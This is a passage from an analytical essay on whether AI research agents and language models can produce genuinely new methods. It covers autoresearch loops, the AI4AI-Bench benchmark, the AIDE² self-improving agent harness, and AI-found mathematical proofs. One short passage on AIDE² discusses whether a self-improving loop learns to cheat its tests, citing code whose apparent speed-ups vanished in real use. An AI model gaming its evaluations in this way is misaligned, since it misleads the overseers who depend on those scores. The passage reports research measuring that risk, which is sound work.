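| TPE | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 together | 0.9739 |

In this comparison, the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 beat CMA-ES on average and trailed TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference. Ferreira and colleagues did not sort the agent's edits by kind, so their experiment cannot show that the edits were hyperparameter search. Chi and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that the edits behave like hyperparameter search and lose to both CMA-ES and TPE.

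Being able to rewrite the training code helped the agent little here. It could change the architecture, the optimiser and the training loop, yet it finished about level with a program that could only adjust 14 settings. Perhaps it seldom tried anything beyond adjusting settings. Or perhaps deeper changes did not help because each run lasted only five minutes, too short for a learning rule that starts slowly but ends better to catch up.

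The best result came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES ran the search and a language model could override its proposal on about 30 per cent of trials. In one run, CMA-ES proposed that every layer of the network attend to the whole text, with a batch of 133,143 tokens (words or word fragments). The model switched every layer to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and rounded the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits the chip. These are useful corrections that an experienced engineer would also make, but they only change the values of existing settings. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80 per cent of the choices, the score worsened to 0.9902.

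### Agents in a rut

An agent can fail to find a better method because it keeps proposing the same changes. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) had a DeepSeek model run Karpathy's loop three times from the same starting program, for 30 trials each. Every time, the model first tried a larger batch, which made the result worse. It then reduced weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and shortened the range of attention, and both changes helped slightly. After that it mostly proposed the same two changes again, with up to 22 rejections in a row.

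Qu and Lu then added an outer loop, in which the same model read the search code, looked for problems and wrote new search code. One version blocked the agent from returning to settings it had recently tried, and another forced it to vary settings it had neglected. Runs with the outer loop lowered the loss by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.009 without it.

Nearly all of the gain came from reducing the batch size. The successful runs cut it from 524,288 tokens to a half or a quarter of that, which allowed more weight updates within five minutes on the graphics card that Qu and Lu used. This is a run-level change, and batch size was among the 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues gave to the classical optimisers. The search techniques also came from established fields, and the prompt had suggested which fields to consult.

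It is unclear whether the new search code even helped find the smaller batch. In another group of three runs, the code failed to load or never took effect, and two of the three found the smaller batch anyway. With three runs per group, some of the difference between 0.045 and 0.009 may also be luck.

Zhao and colleagues ran six models through the same loop and measured how widely each one explored. Between 84 and 96 per cent of the proposals were new to the run if a new value for an old variable counts as a new idea, but only 22 to 48 per cent were new if the variable or combination of variables also had to be new. GPT-5.5 explored least, and 64 of its 100 proposals changed the same variables as the previous one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 explored most.

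Models that explored more widely tended to improve the program more. The correlation across six models was 0.788, with a *p*-value of 0.063, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 6 per cent of the time if the two were unrelated. But Zhao and colleagues tested four measures of creativity. If the tests were independent, at least one would look this strong by chance about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.937⁴).

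Zhao and colleagues also found that first-time changes to a variable made up 37 per cent of proposals but 63 per cent of the total improvement. Among the edits that the agents kept, first-time changes gained about three times as much as new values for variables already changed. Timing may explain this better than breadth of exploration, because an agent can change a variable for the first time only once, and many of those changes come early, when the program still has its largest flaws. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to make an agent explore more widely and see whether it did better, which the researchers leave to future work.

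None of this shows that the agents that explored more widely had newer ideas. A variable that is new to a run may be a standard textbook technique, such as weight decay. The study's measure of historical novelty can't show it either, because it depends on whether models name their sources.

Better guidance can also help an agent choose among its ideas. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model with a statistical model that predicts how well each proposed program will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The system tests the proposals that look promising or informative. On autoresearch, it lowered the loss 2.4 times as much as the language model alone did from the same starting point. Yu and colleagues call a result a discovery when it is non-trivial and previously unknown, but they add that a result new to the agent may already be known in the field.

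Yang (2026) makes a related claim in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, that AI can search a larger space of learning-algorithm configurations than researchers could by hand. A larger space may contain better methods, but it could consist entirely of untried combinations of known parts. Whether searching it is enough for a breakthrough depends on how much those combinations improve on existing methods.

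### A benchmark for training algorithms

In August 2026, Chi and colleagues published AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can improve training algorithms in real research code. Its ten repositories each use a different kind of algorithm. The tasks include fine-tuning a model to write programs, training one to play a puzzle game, making one forget specified facts, and removing most of a model's weights without ruining it.

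Chi and colleagues give an agent four hours on one advanced chip. It can read and rewrite the code, run experiments and check its progress against a quick test any number of times. The researchers then keep only its source code, run it from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent never sees. On one task, the agent can test its model on a standard set of mathematics problems, but the final score comes from a harder competition. The researchers run and score the repository's original code the same way, with the same chip and time limit.

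The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues put them on one scale. A useless model scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. If *b* is the original algorithm's result, *m* the perfect one and *x* the agent's, then an agent that beats the original scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (*x* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*).

In one task, agents start with 72 versions of an image classifier and look for the best way to average their weights. The best submission raised accuracy from the original method's 0.686 to 0.701, a gain of 0.015 out of a possible 0.314, and received a score of 0.143.

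Chi and colleagues tested six models at several levels of reasoning effort, for 29 combinations in all. Each combination attempted all ten tasks, and the mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm.

A perfect score is often impossible, so an average of 0.250 doesn't mean that an expert would have scored several times higher. In the task of removing weights, for example, a perfect score requires a model that predicts every word of ordinary text with certainty, which no model could do. About half of the 124 failures scored at least 0.095, so those agents left the algorithm almost as good as they found it. Another 19 attempts scored zero because the agent submitted nothing usable or its code never produced a valid model.

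However, two tasks account for much of the success. The average score was about 0.34 on the puzzle game and 0.33 on removing weights. It was about 0.12 across the other eight tasks, barely above the original algorithms. No submission scored above 0.13 on fine-tuning a model to write programs, on training a small model to imitate a larger one, or on generating molecules.

### What the agents changed

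A separate language model read the submissions and sorted their changes into the run-level and learning-level families described earlier. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 141 had only run-level changes. The other 122 had learning-level changes, usually along with some run-level ones. Among these, 87 altered the loss, 66 added a new source of supervision, and 21 changed the training data, with some doing more than one.

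The 122 learning-level submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Chi and colleagues conclude that most of the available improvement lies in changing how the model learns, and that agents try this too rarely.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (its standard error is 0.022), but it is less certain that learning-level changes caused the higher scores. Without the puzzle game, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so this one task accounts for nearly half of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the task of removing weights, where the original method does no training and almost any sensible training afterwards would help. Stronger models also made learning-level changes more often and might have scored higher whatever they changed, though Chi and colleagues found that learning-level changes scored higher within four of the five models they compared. To measure the effect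 properly, they would have to randomly assign the kind of change each agent makes.

At the lowest reasoning effort setting, 8 per cent of agents' submissions changed how the model learns, compared with 64 per cent at the highest. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues think extra reasoning mainly makes agents more likely to try deeper changes.

That may be part of it, but the agents also did more work. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the median number of evaluations in the four hours rose from 4 to 16. Twelve of the 19 attempts that scored zero were at the two lowest settings, so some of the improvement came from submitting code that ran. More effort didn't help every model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.288 at medium effort and 0.225 at maximum. It solved every puzzle in the puzzle game at its three lower settings, but less than a quarter of them at the two higher ones. One attempt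 per task is too few to tell whether the extra reasoning hurt its performance or it was unlucky.

### Three submissions in detail

Chi and colleagues describe three learning-level submissions closely, and each changed what kind of problem the task was.

The puzzle game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The original code used reinforcement learning to train a model that solved 17 per cent of the test puzzles. Several agents dropped reinforcement learning. They generated many puzzles, labelled each position with its optimal move and trained the model to imitate those moves, which produced a perfect score. One agent also let the model play, labelled the positions it reached with the correct moves and added them to the training data. This corrects a weakness of plain imitation, which doesn't train a model on the positions that its own mistakes lead to.

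Researchers published that last technique, called DAgger, in 2011. It was an excellent choice, and someone who took the reinforcement learning for granted would have missed it. But it works here because a conventional program can solve Sokoban and supply the right answers. No such program exists for the problems that matter most to AI developers, such as how to do original research, and that is largely why they use reinforcement learning.

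In the second case, an agent had to remove about 70 per cent of a language model's weights. The original method ranks the weights, deletes the least important and stops. It leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely words. The agent used a different rule for choosing and updating the remaining weights, then trained the pruned model to imitate the unpruned one, which lowered perplexity to about 13. Its first attempt had given 572. The agent traced that failure to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, so the program measured the wrong part of the network.

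Distillation, which trains a smaller or damaged model to imitate a better one, was already a standard technique. The agent recognised that the rules allowed it here, although the original method involved no training.

The third agent worked on averaging the 72 image classifiers. It first rebuilt the quick test so that trying one combination took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, which let it compare five methods. The two best scored 0.7025 and 0.7020 on the agent's own test. One adds a model to the average only if it helps, and the other learns how much weight to give each model. The 2022 paper that introduced this kind of averaging had already described both.

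All three submissions are learning-level, and none is new to the field. The agents did question how the repository had framed the problem and diagnose what was going wrong, which sceptics often say models can't do. In Boden's terms, they dropped a rule that the original code had followed, but the rule was specific to that repository, and other researchers had long worked without it. Chi and colleagues judge that present agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one".

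A new method may have gone unnoticed among the other 119 learning-level submissions, because the language model that sorted them looked only at the kind of change and did not search the literature. Chi and colleagues have released every scored submission, so specialists could check. A new learning rule might also have scored poorly because the agent had only four hours to make it work.

AI4AI-Bench tested only agents, so it has no human scores for comparison. A good researcher who had never seen these repositories might spend four hours mostly adjusting the learning rate too. Testing the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, that people invent methods where agents tune existing ones, would require both groups to attempt the same tasks under the same limits. The benchmark also predates GPT-6 Astra.

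### Automated searches that found new learning rules

Automated search has produced learning-level methods that were new to the field, though under much narrower conditions. Chi and colleagues cite Lion, an update rule that researchers at Google found in 2023 through an evolutionary search over short programs, without a language model. Lion saves memory by keeping one running average for each weight where Adam keeps two. It uses only the sign of its result, so every weight moves by the same amount. Other researchers have adopted the rule for some training runs.

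Language models have since done something similar. In 2024, Lu, Holt and colleagues asked one to write new loss functions for training on human preferences, tested each by training a model with it, and gave the results back to the language model. The best function combined two familiar losses in a new formula, which is a learning-level change.

Neither result is a breakthrough in the sense used here, since neither changed which problems researchers could solve. People also did much of the work by narrowing the question. Lion's designers chose to search for an update rule, and Lu, Holt and colleagues chose to search for a loss function. Chi and colleagues point out that earlier searches of this kind covered a compact space and used short tests. An agent working in a whole repository must first work out whether the loss, the data or the update rule is limiting the model.

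Still, these cases are evidence that automated search can do more than tune existing methods. It can find a new rule when people have identified the right part of the algorithm to change and a short experiment can measure the benefit. In AI4AI-Bench, where agents had to identify that part themselves, most adjusted settings instead.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Bootstrapping also requires an improved system to be good at finding the next improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents.

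AIDE² changes a language model's harness but not the model itself. The harness is the code around the model that determines which earlier solution to build on, what information to show the model and how to check its work. One agent proposes a change to another agent's harness. The changed agent then works on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks with a fixed budget, and a hidden test grades its solutions. The system accepts a change only if the average grade is higher than the previous best.

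In eight days the system tried 99 changes and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final version also did well on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Original agent | After seven changes | Weco's engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
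| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The lead over Weco's agent is clear in the programming contests and negligible on research code, where the standard error is about one percentage point. The original agent was deliberately simple, so some of the seven changes may have restored features any engineer would add. But the weather result is impressive, because the selection tasks included nothing like it.

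The changes are sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one divides its effort among five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive. It picks a style using a formula from 2002 that balances those that have done well against those it has tried less often. It also replaces the full history of past attempts with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about fifty times shorter. One addition, meant to avoid choosing a result that scored well by luck, never changed a choice. Srikanth and colleagues also matched most of a sample of rejected proposals to known methods, including separate evolving populations and majority votes.

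Two findings are evidence against the fear that such a loop will merely learn to cheat its tests. On separate tasks that involved speeding up code, the original agent's code either lost most of its apparent speed-up in real use or crashed in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for the final agent. The system also found that a grading script crashed if any test case failed, and repaired the script.

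A better harness, the code around a model, can partly replace a better model. On the programming contests, with the same budget, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. In the machine-learning competitions, however, Fable 5 did not measurably improve with the new harness. If stronger models depend less on the harness, these gains may shrink as models improve.

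In the test that matters most for bootstrapping, Srikanth and colleagues then put the version of the agent from about halfway through the run in charge of proposing changes. For comparison, they gave the same job to Weco's engineered agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent. The self-improved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780, and Weco's agent with 0.782.

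The self-improved agent may have worked faster, since it got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while Weco's agent took about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. The test may also have been unable to show a difference, since all the averages ended close to the 0.778 that the first run had reached. A harder set of tasks might show one.

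In the first run, the system accepted changes at steps 2 and 6, then needed about 16 steps for each of the next five. This slowdown would be expected if improvements were getting harder to find faster than the loop was getting better at finding them, but Weco's agent proposed every change in that run, so the loop never benefited from its own improvements. Testing whether it can would require promoting each improved agent in turn and repeating the whole process many times. Srikanth and colleagues say that even a decisive version of their single comparison would cost too much.

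## What discoveries in mathematics and science show about insight

The best evidence that a language model can have an original idea comes from mathematics, where a model can test an idea without training runs and a correct proof settles the question. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (2025), many researchers in October 2025 could not see how systems trained on existing human knowledge would contribute new insights. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that most specialists had believed for decades.

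### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjectured answer. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes everyone in his field has thought about the problem.

If *n* points are spaced 1 apart along a line, they form *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1 and each pair contains two points. Some longer distances occur more often in the grid. For example, a point away from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, since 25 is 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size changes those distances to 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs.

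Each point has 32 partners at distance √1105, which gives about 16*n* pairs. The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and multiplying it by another prime that is also one more than a multiple of four doubles the count. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid has to be big enough to contain the distance, so the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. For any fixed *δ* above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*^(1+*δ*) once *n* is large enough.

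OpenAI's model showed that for some fixed *δ*, there are arrangements of ever more points that reach *n*^(1+*δ*).

### How the new construction works

Mathematicians can treat the grid as the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Each prime of the right kind splits into two factors like this, and choosing different factors gives different points at the same distance, so each extra prime doubles the count.

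Erdős got more choices by using more primes. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger number systems, in which one ordinary prime can split into many factors. The size of such a system is called its degree, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. The number of choices grows exponentially with the degree.

A number in one of these larger systems has several complex coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in the plane. The construction collects the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed window, then plots each number using only one coordinate. In the systems it uses, a number that is one unit from zero in one coordinate is one unit from zero in all of them. Adding such a number to one in the collection moves its plotted point by exactly one unit, and the result stays inside the window unless the original number was near the edge.

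Both the number of points and the number of partners then grow exponentially with the degree. Suppose, for illustration, that a system of degree 2*f* gives *n* = 1,000*ᶠ* points with 2*ᶠ* partners each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about *n*^0.1 partners however large *f* becomes. Erdős's conjecture ruled out this kind of fixed power.

In most sequences of number systems, the numbers become sparser as the degree rises, which would cancel the gain. Number theorists already knew of sequences, called infinite class field towers, in which the sparseness stays bounded.

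The gain is tiny for any realistic *n*. The model gave no value for *δ*, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that it can be 0.014. At that value, *n*^*δ* reaches 2 only when *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture was about growth, so any fixed *δ* disproves it.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI (2026) found the proof while testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proofs. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and staff then used Codex to improve the explanation. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine outside mathematicians published a checked and simplified version of the proof, along with their individual opinions of it.

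People improved the proof considerably. The model had used many fixed primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. But the central idea was already in the model's version.

Most of the ideas were already in the literature. Number theorists had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and a 2007 technique by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh resembles the step that produces many numbers of size 1. Alon and colleagues say the new idea was to let the degree of the number system grow without limit.

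Sawin explained why people could easily have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more of its numbers. This gives the same bound as before, whichever system you pick, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found the prospect "very scary" because such calculations take a long time and often fail.

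Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, says a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough about class field towers to find the counterexample. Few people would have met all these conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote the commentary could have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But without the model's result, they would have had no particular reason to look.

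Timothy Gowers proposed measuring how much insight a proof needs by counting the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If each hint settles one yes-or-no choice, ten hints pick out one route among 1,024, few enough for a patient searcher to try them all, while forty hints pick out one among about a trillion. Gowers guessed, in what he admitted was wild speculation, that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short sequence of hints, starting with "look for a counterexample", and that an earlier proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a closely related problem would need many more.

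Even so, the model did more than try routes at random. Arul Shankar read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and found that most of it was devoted to finding a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas but worked out the crucial one methodically. This fits the definition of insight used here, because the model picked out the idea before it had a proof that the idea worked. Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

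A different system, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), later came close to the same idea. It coordinates many agents, and it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. Its developers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew the conjecture was false and had cleared one of Bloom's hurdles when they chose the problem. Still, the result suggests that the discovery did not depend on one lucky run of one company's model.

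Whether the construction is a qualitative breakthrough depends on what others do with it. Logical Intelligence had a computer-checked version of the disproof within eight days, according to the references in *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), and work such as *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) followed in June. These check or refine the same result. Sawin tried extending the method to two related problems, distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. Bloom thinks the construction shows that number theory can contribute more to geometry than people suspected, but introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

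### How often models succeed

Announcements of solutions leave out the failures, and often the cost and the human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark from Epoch AI, avoids this by giving a result for every problem on a fixed list. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access but could use a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean that an independent checker accepted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

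Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different configurations. Across all its attempts it solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture about | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
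| Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Possible growth rates for networks that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The second and third of these were the two successes in the fixed-budget run. Erdős made the first conjecture in 1931, when he was 18. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, every subset has a different sum, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. Mathematicians had found sets of *n* numbers with this property whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2*ⁿ*. Erdős thought the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*, and Astra disproved this.

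At $300 per attempt, with two successes in 68 attempts, a solution costs about $10,000. The full set of attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, although some of that money was spent solving the same conjectures again. For a famous open problem, either figure is modest compared with a mathematician's salary.

More attempts helped on some problems but made no difference on most. Astra succeeded in 14 of about 200 completed attempts (7 per cent), but all 14 were on the same five conjectures. It failed on another 56 conjectures after between two and five attempts at each. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would almost certainly have been spread over more conjectures. Astra sometimes found several ways to solve the same conjecture. Its six disproofs of the colouring conjecture used three distinct arguments, by Adamczewski and Bloom's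 preliminary count.

The 63 failures are weak evidence that models lack insight, because the list contains only conjectures that human mathematicians had also failed to solve. The failures may also understate what Astra can do, since a model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

The results also weaken one reason for discounting the unit distance result. Gowers had been relieved that OpenAI's model found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a computer might stumble on one by trying many things. But three of Astra's five solutions are proofs. The colouring result counts as a disproof, but it required a general theorem that three colours always suffice if a network is close enough to two-colourable. Mathematicians have not yet fully understood any of the five, so it is too early to say how many contain a significant new idea.

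### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay's official statement of the problem allows a solver to show this for a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

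On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a fluid can do so (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had worked for 88 hours and written some 130 billion tokens. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

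People guided this search much more than they guided the unit distance proof. OpenAI's staff started it after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect useful findings from each group and pass them to the others.

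The main strategy also came from humans, according to Quanta Magazine. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had layered infinitely many well-behaved flows to build one that reaches infinite speed. However, the prize problem requires a smooth outside force, and the force in their construction was not smooth. OpenAI's agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

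By late November, the proof was probably correct but not fully understood. OpenAI had published a 166-page paper and a version in Lean, which took another 17 hours to produce. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in September that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

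Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026) reports that, as of 22 November, Clay had said the problem had "apparently been settled" but had not finished its review. Clay's rules also require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. The version without an outside force was less certain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had posted an AI-assisted proof of it on 20 November, but had not yet released data needed to check a key step.

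### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, in a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of objects.

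Describing the release as 722 verified discoveries would therefore be wrong. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the text, as the Navier–Stokes case shows. For the others, specialists have to check the argument itself. The number of manuscripts also doesn't show whether any result contains an idea that other mathematicians will use.

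### Who had the idea?

When a mathematician doesn't cite closely related work, colleagues usually assume they didn't know about it. Wood points out that nobody can assume this about a model that has, in some sense, read everything. OpenAI's original unit distance paper did not properly credit several related ideas. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the chain of thought suggests that the model drew on papers about class field towers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna.

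Private work makes the question harder to answer. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts of their work on fluids in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

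A similar dispute arose in biology. On 23 September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited its model with a part in discovering the enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

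The group's statement doesn't establish how much insight came from the model. If the researchers gave Claude only measurements, and Claude was the first to see what the measurements meant, the central idea could still be the model's. If they told Claude what they thought the system did, it may have contributed only a useful check or a clearer explanation. Dated transcripts would help distinguish these cases, as would running the same model on the problem without the group's material, provided that material wasn't in its training data.

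Until such records are public, the enzyme is poor evidence for either side of the debate about insight. The unit distance result is much stronger evidence because people who had worked on the problem for years had not solved it, and most had not been looking for a counterexample.

### Solving problems and creating concepts

In all the mathematical cases, people had written down the question beforehand, so everyone could agree on what would count as an answer. A new concept or theory changes which questions people ask. The Gaussian integers, for example, let mathematicians ask about factorisation in a larger number system, and Erdős's grid was one of their many later uses.

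Solving a hard problem can require some of the same skill. To prove a long theorem, a model has to invent intermediate statements and decide which are worth proving. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. In the unit distance proof, the model had to formulate a new question about number systems of growing degree before it could apply the known theory. But a lemma may be useful in only one proof, while a concept has to be useful elsewhere too. Guth and Katz's proof, for example, brought new tools into geometry that other researchers used to solve many more problems.

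Several of the largest AI results completed programmes that people had started. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part of another Millennium problem, that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November but did not claim to understand the full proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, sees no comparable starting point for the second part and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". A model solving it soon would be much better evidence that models can supply the central concepts themselves.

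The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is harder to classify. Alpöge announced it on 20 November, and the next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. The Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand.

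The proof is 17 million lines of code. It may contain a new concept that would change number theory, or it may be an enormous calculation using an approach that Alpöge chose. Lean cannot determine which, and nobody has read the whole proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that mathematicians had mainly wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

The discoveries so far are much better evidence that models can solve problems than that they can create theories. But they don't show that models cannot create concepts, and Gowers expects that models will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

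### What carries over to algorithms for AI

OpenAI argued in its unit distance announcement that AI would soon take a serious role in the creative parts of research, especially AI research itself. There is a reasonable case for this. The transformer combined familiar parts and dropped an assumption that most earlier designs shared, and a general-purpose model did something similar in geometry, against the prevailing opinion of experts. AI research probably has neglected approaches too, and a model can spend time on ideas that researchers would consider too risky for their careers.

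Models may also contribute directly to the theory of algorithms. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and released the model's output for experts to study. If the result holds, it will change what computer scientists think is possible. However, proving that a faster algorithm exists does not guarantee one that is faster on real inputs, as the theoretical methods for multiplying matrices show.

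The analogy with mathematics is weakest when it comes to testing. A model working on mathematics can reject a bad idea by finding a contradiction, and a proof checker can reject a false proof with little computation, so a 3 per cent success rate is acceptable. Researchers have no theorem for predicting whether a new network design will produce a better language model. They have to train models to find out, and small tests may not predict results at full scale.

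In Sawin's account of the unit distance problem, the obvious first generalisation of Erdős's grid gave no improvement, so a search that kept only changes with better scores would have abandoned it. OpenAI's model got further by reasoning about what would happen in systems of growing degree. To do the same with training methods, a model would need to predict which ideas that look unpromising will work in a larger run, and the theory of neural networks helps far less with this than number theory does with geometry.

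Some AI research does consist of problems that have already been stated, such as reaching a given loss with less computation. That problem has a clear measure of success, even if each measurement is expensive. But translation scores did not measure the transformer's most important uses, and a model that only answers the question it receives might solve the translation problem without identifying those uses.

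OpenAI's experience suggests that the carry-over was slow at first. The company released GPT-6 Astra more than three months after the unit distance result, yet its researchers credited people with every central idea in the main training stage. Codex first received some of the credit for ideas with GPT-6.2 Astra.

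## Whether a model can form an idea that its training does not contain

Some sceptics consider benchmark results and even new theorems irrelevant, because they think a system that learns to predict text can only reproduce what the text contained. If they are right, the unit distance proof is less original than it looks, and no number of research agents will produce the next breakthrough in AI.

### Zahavy's argument

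Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on its theorem-proving system AlphaProof, has set out a detailed version of this argument. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, the street is getting wet.
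- Induction infers a rule from many cases. If the street has been wet after every shower so far, rain probably wets the street.
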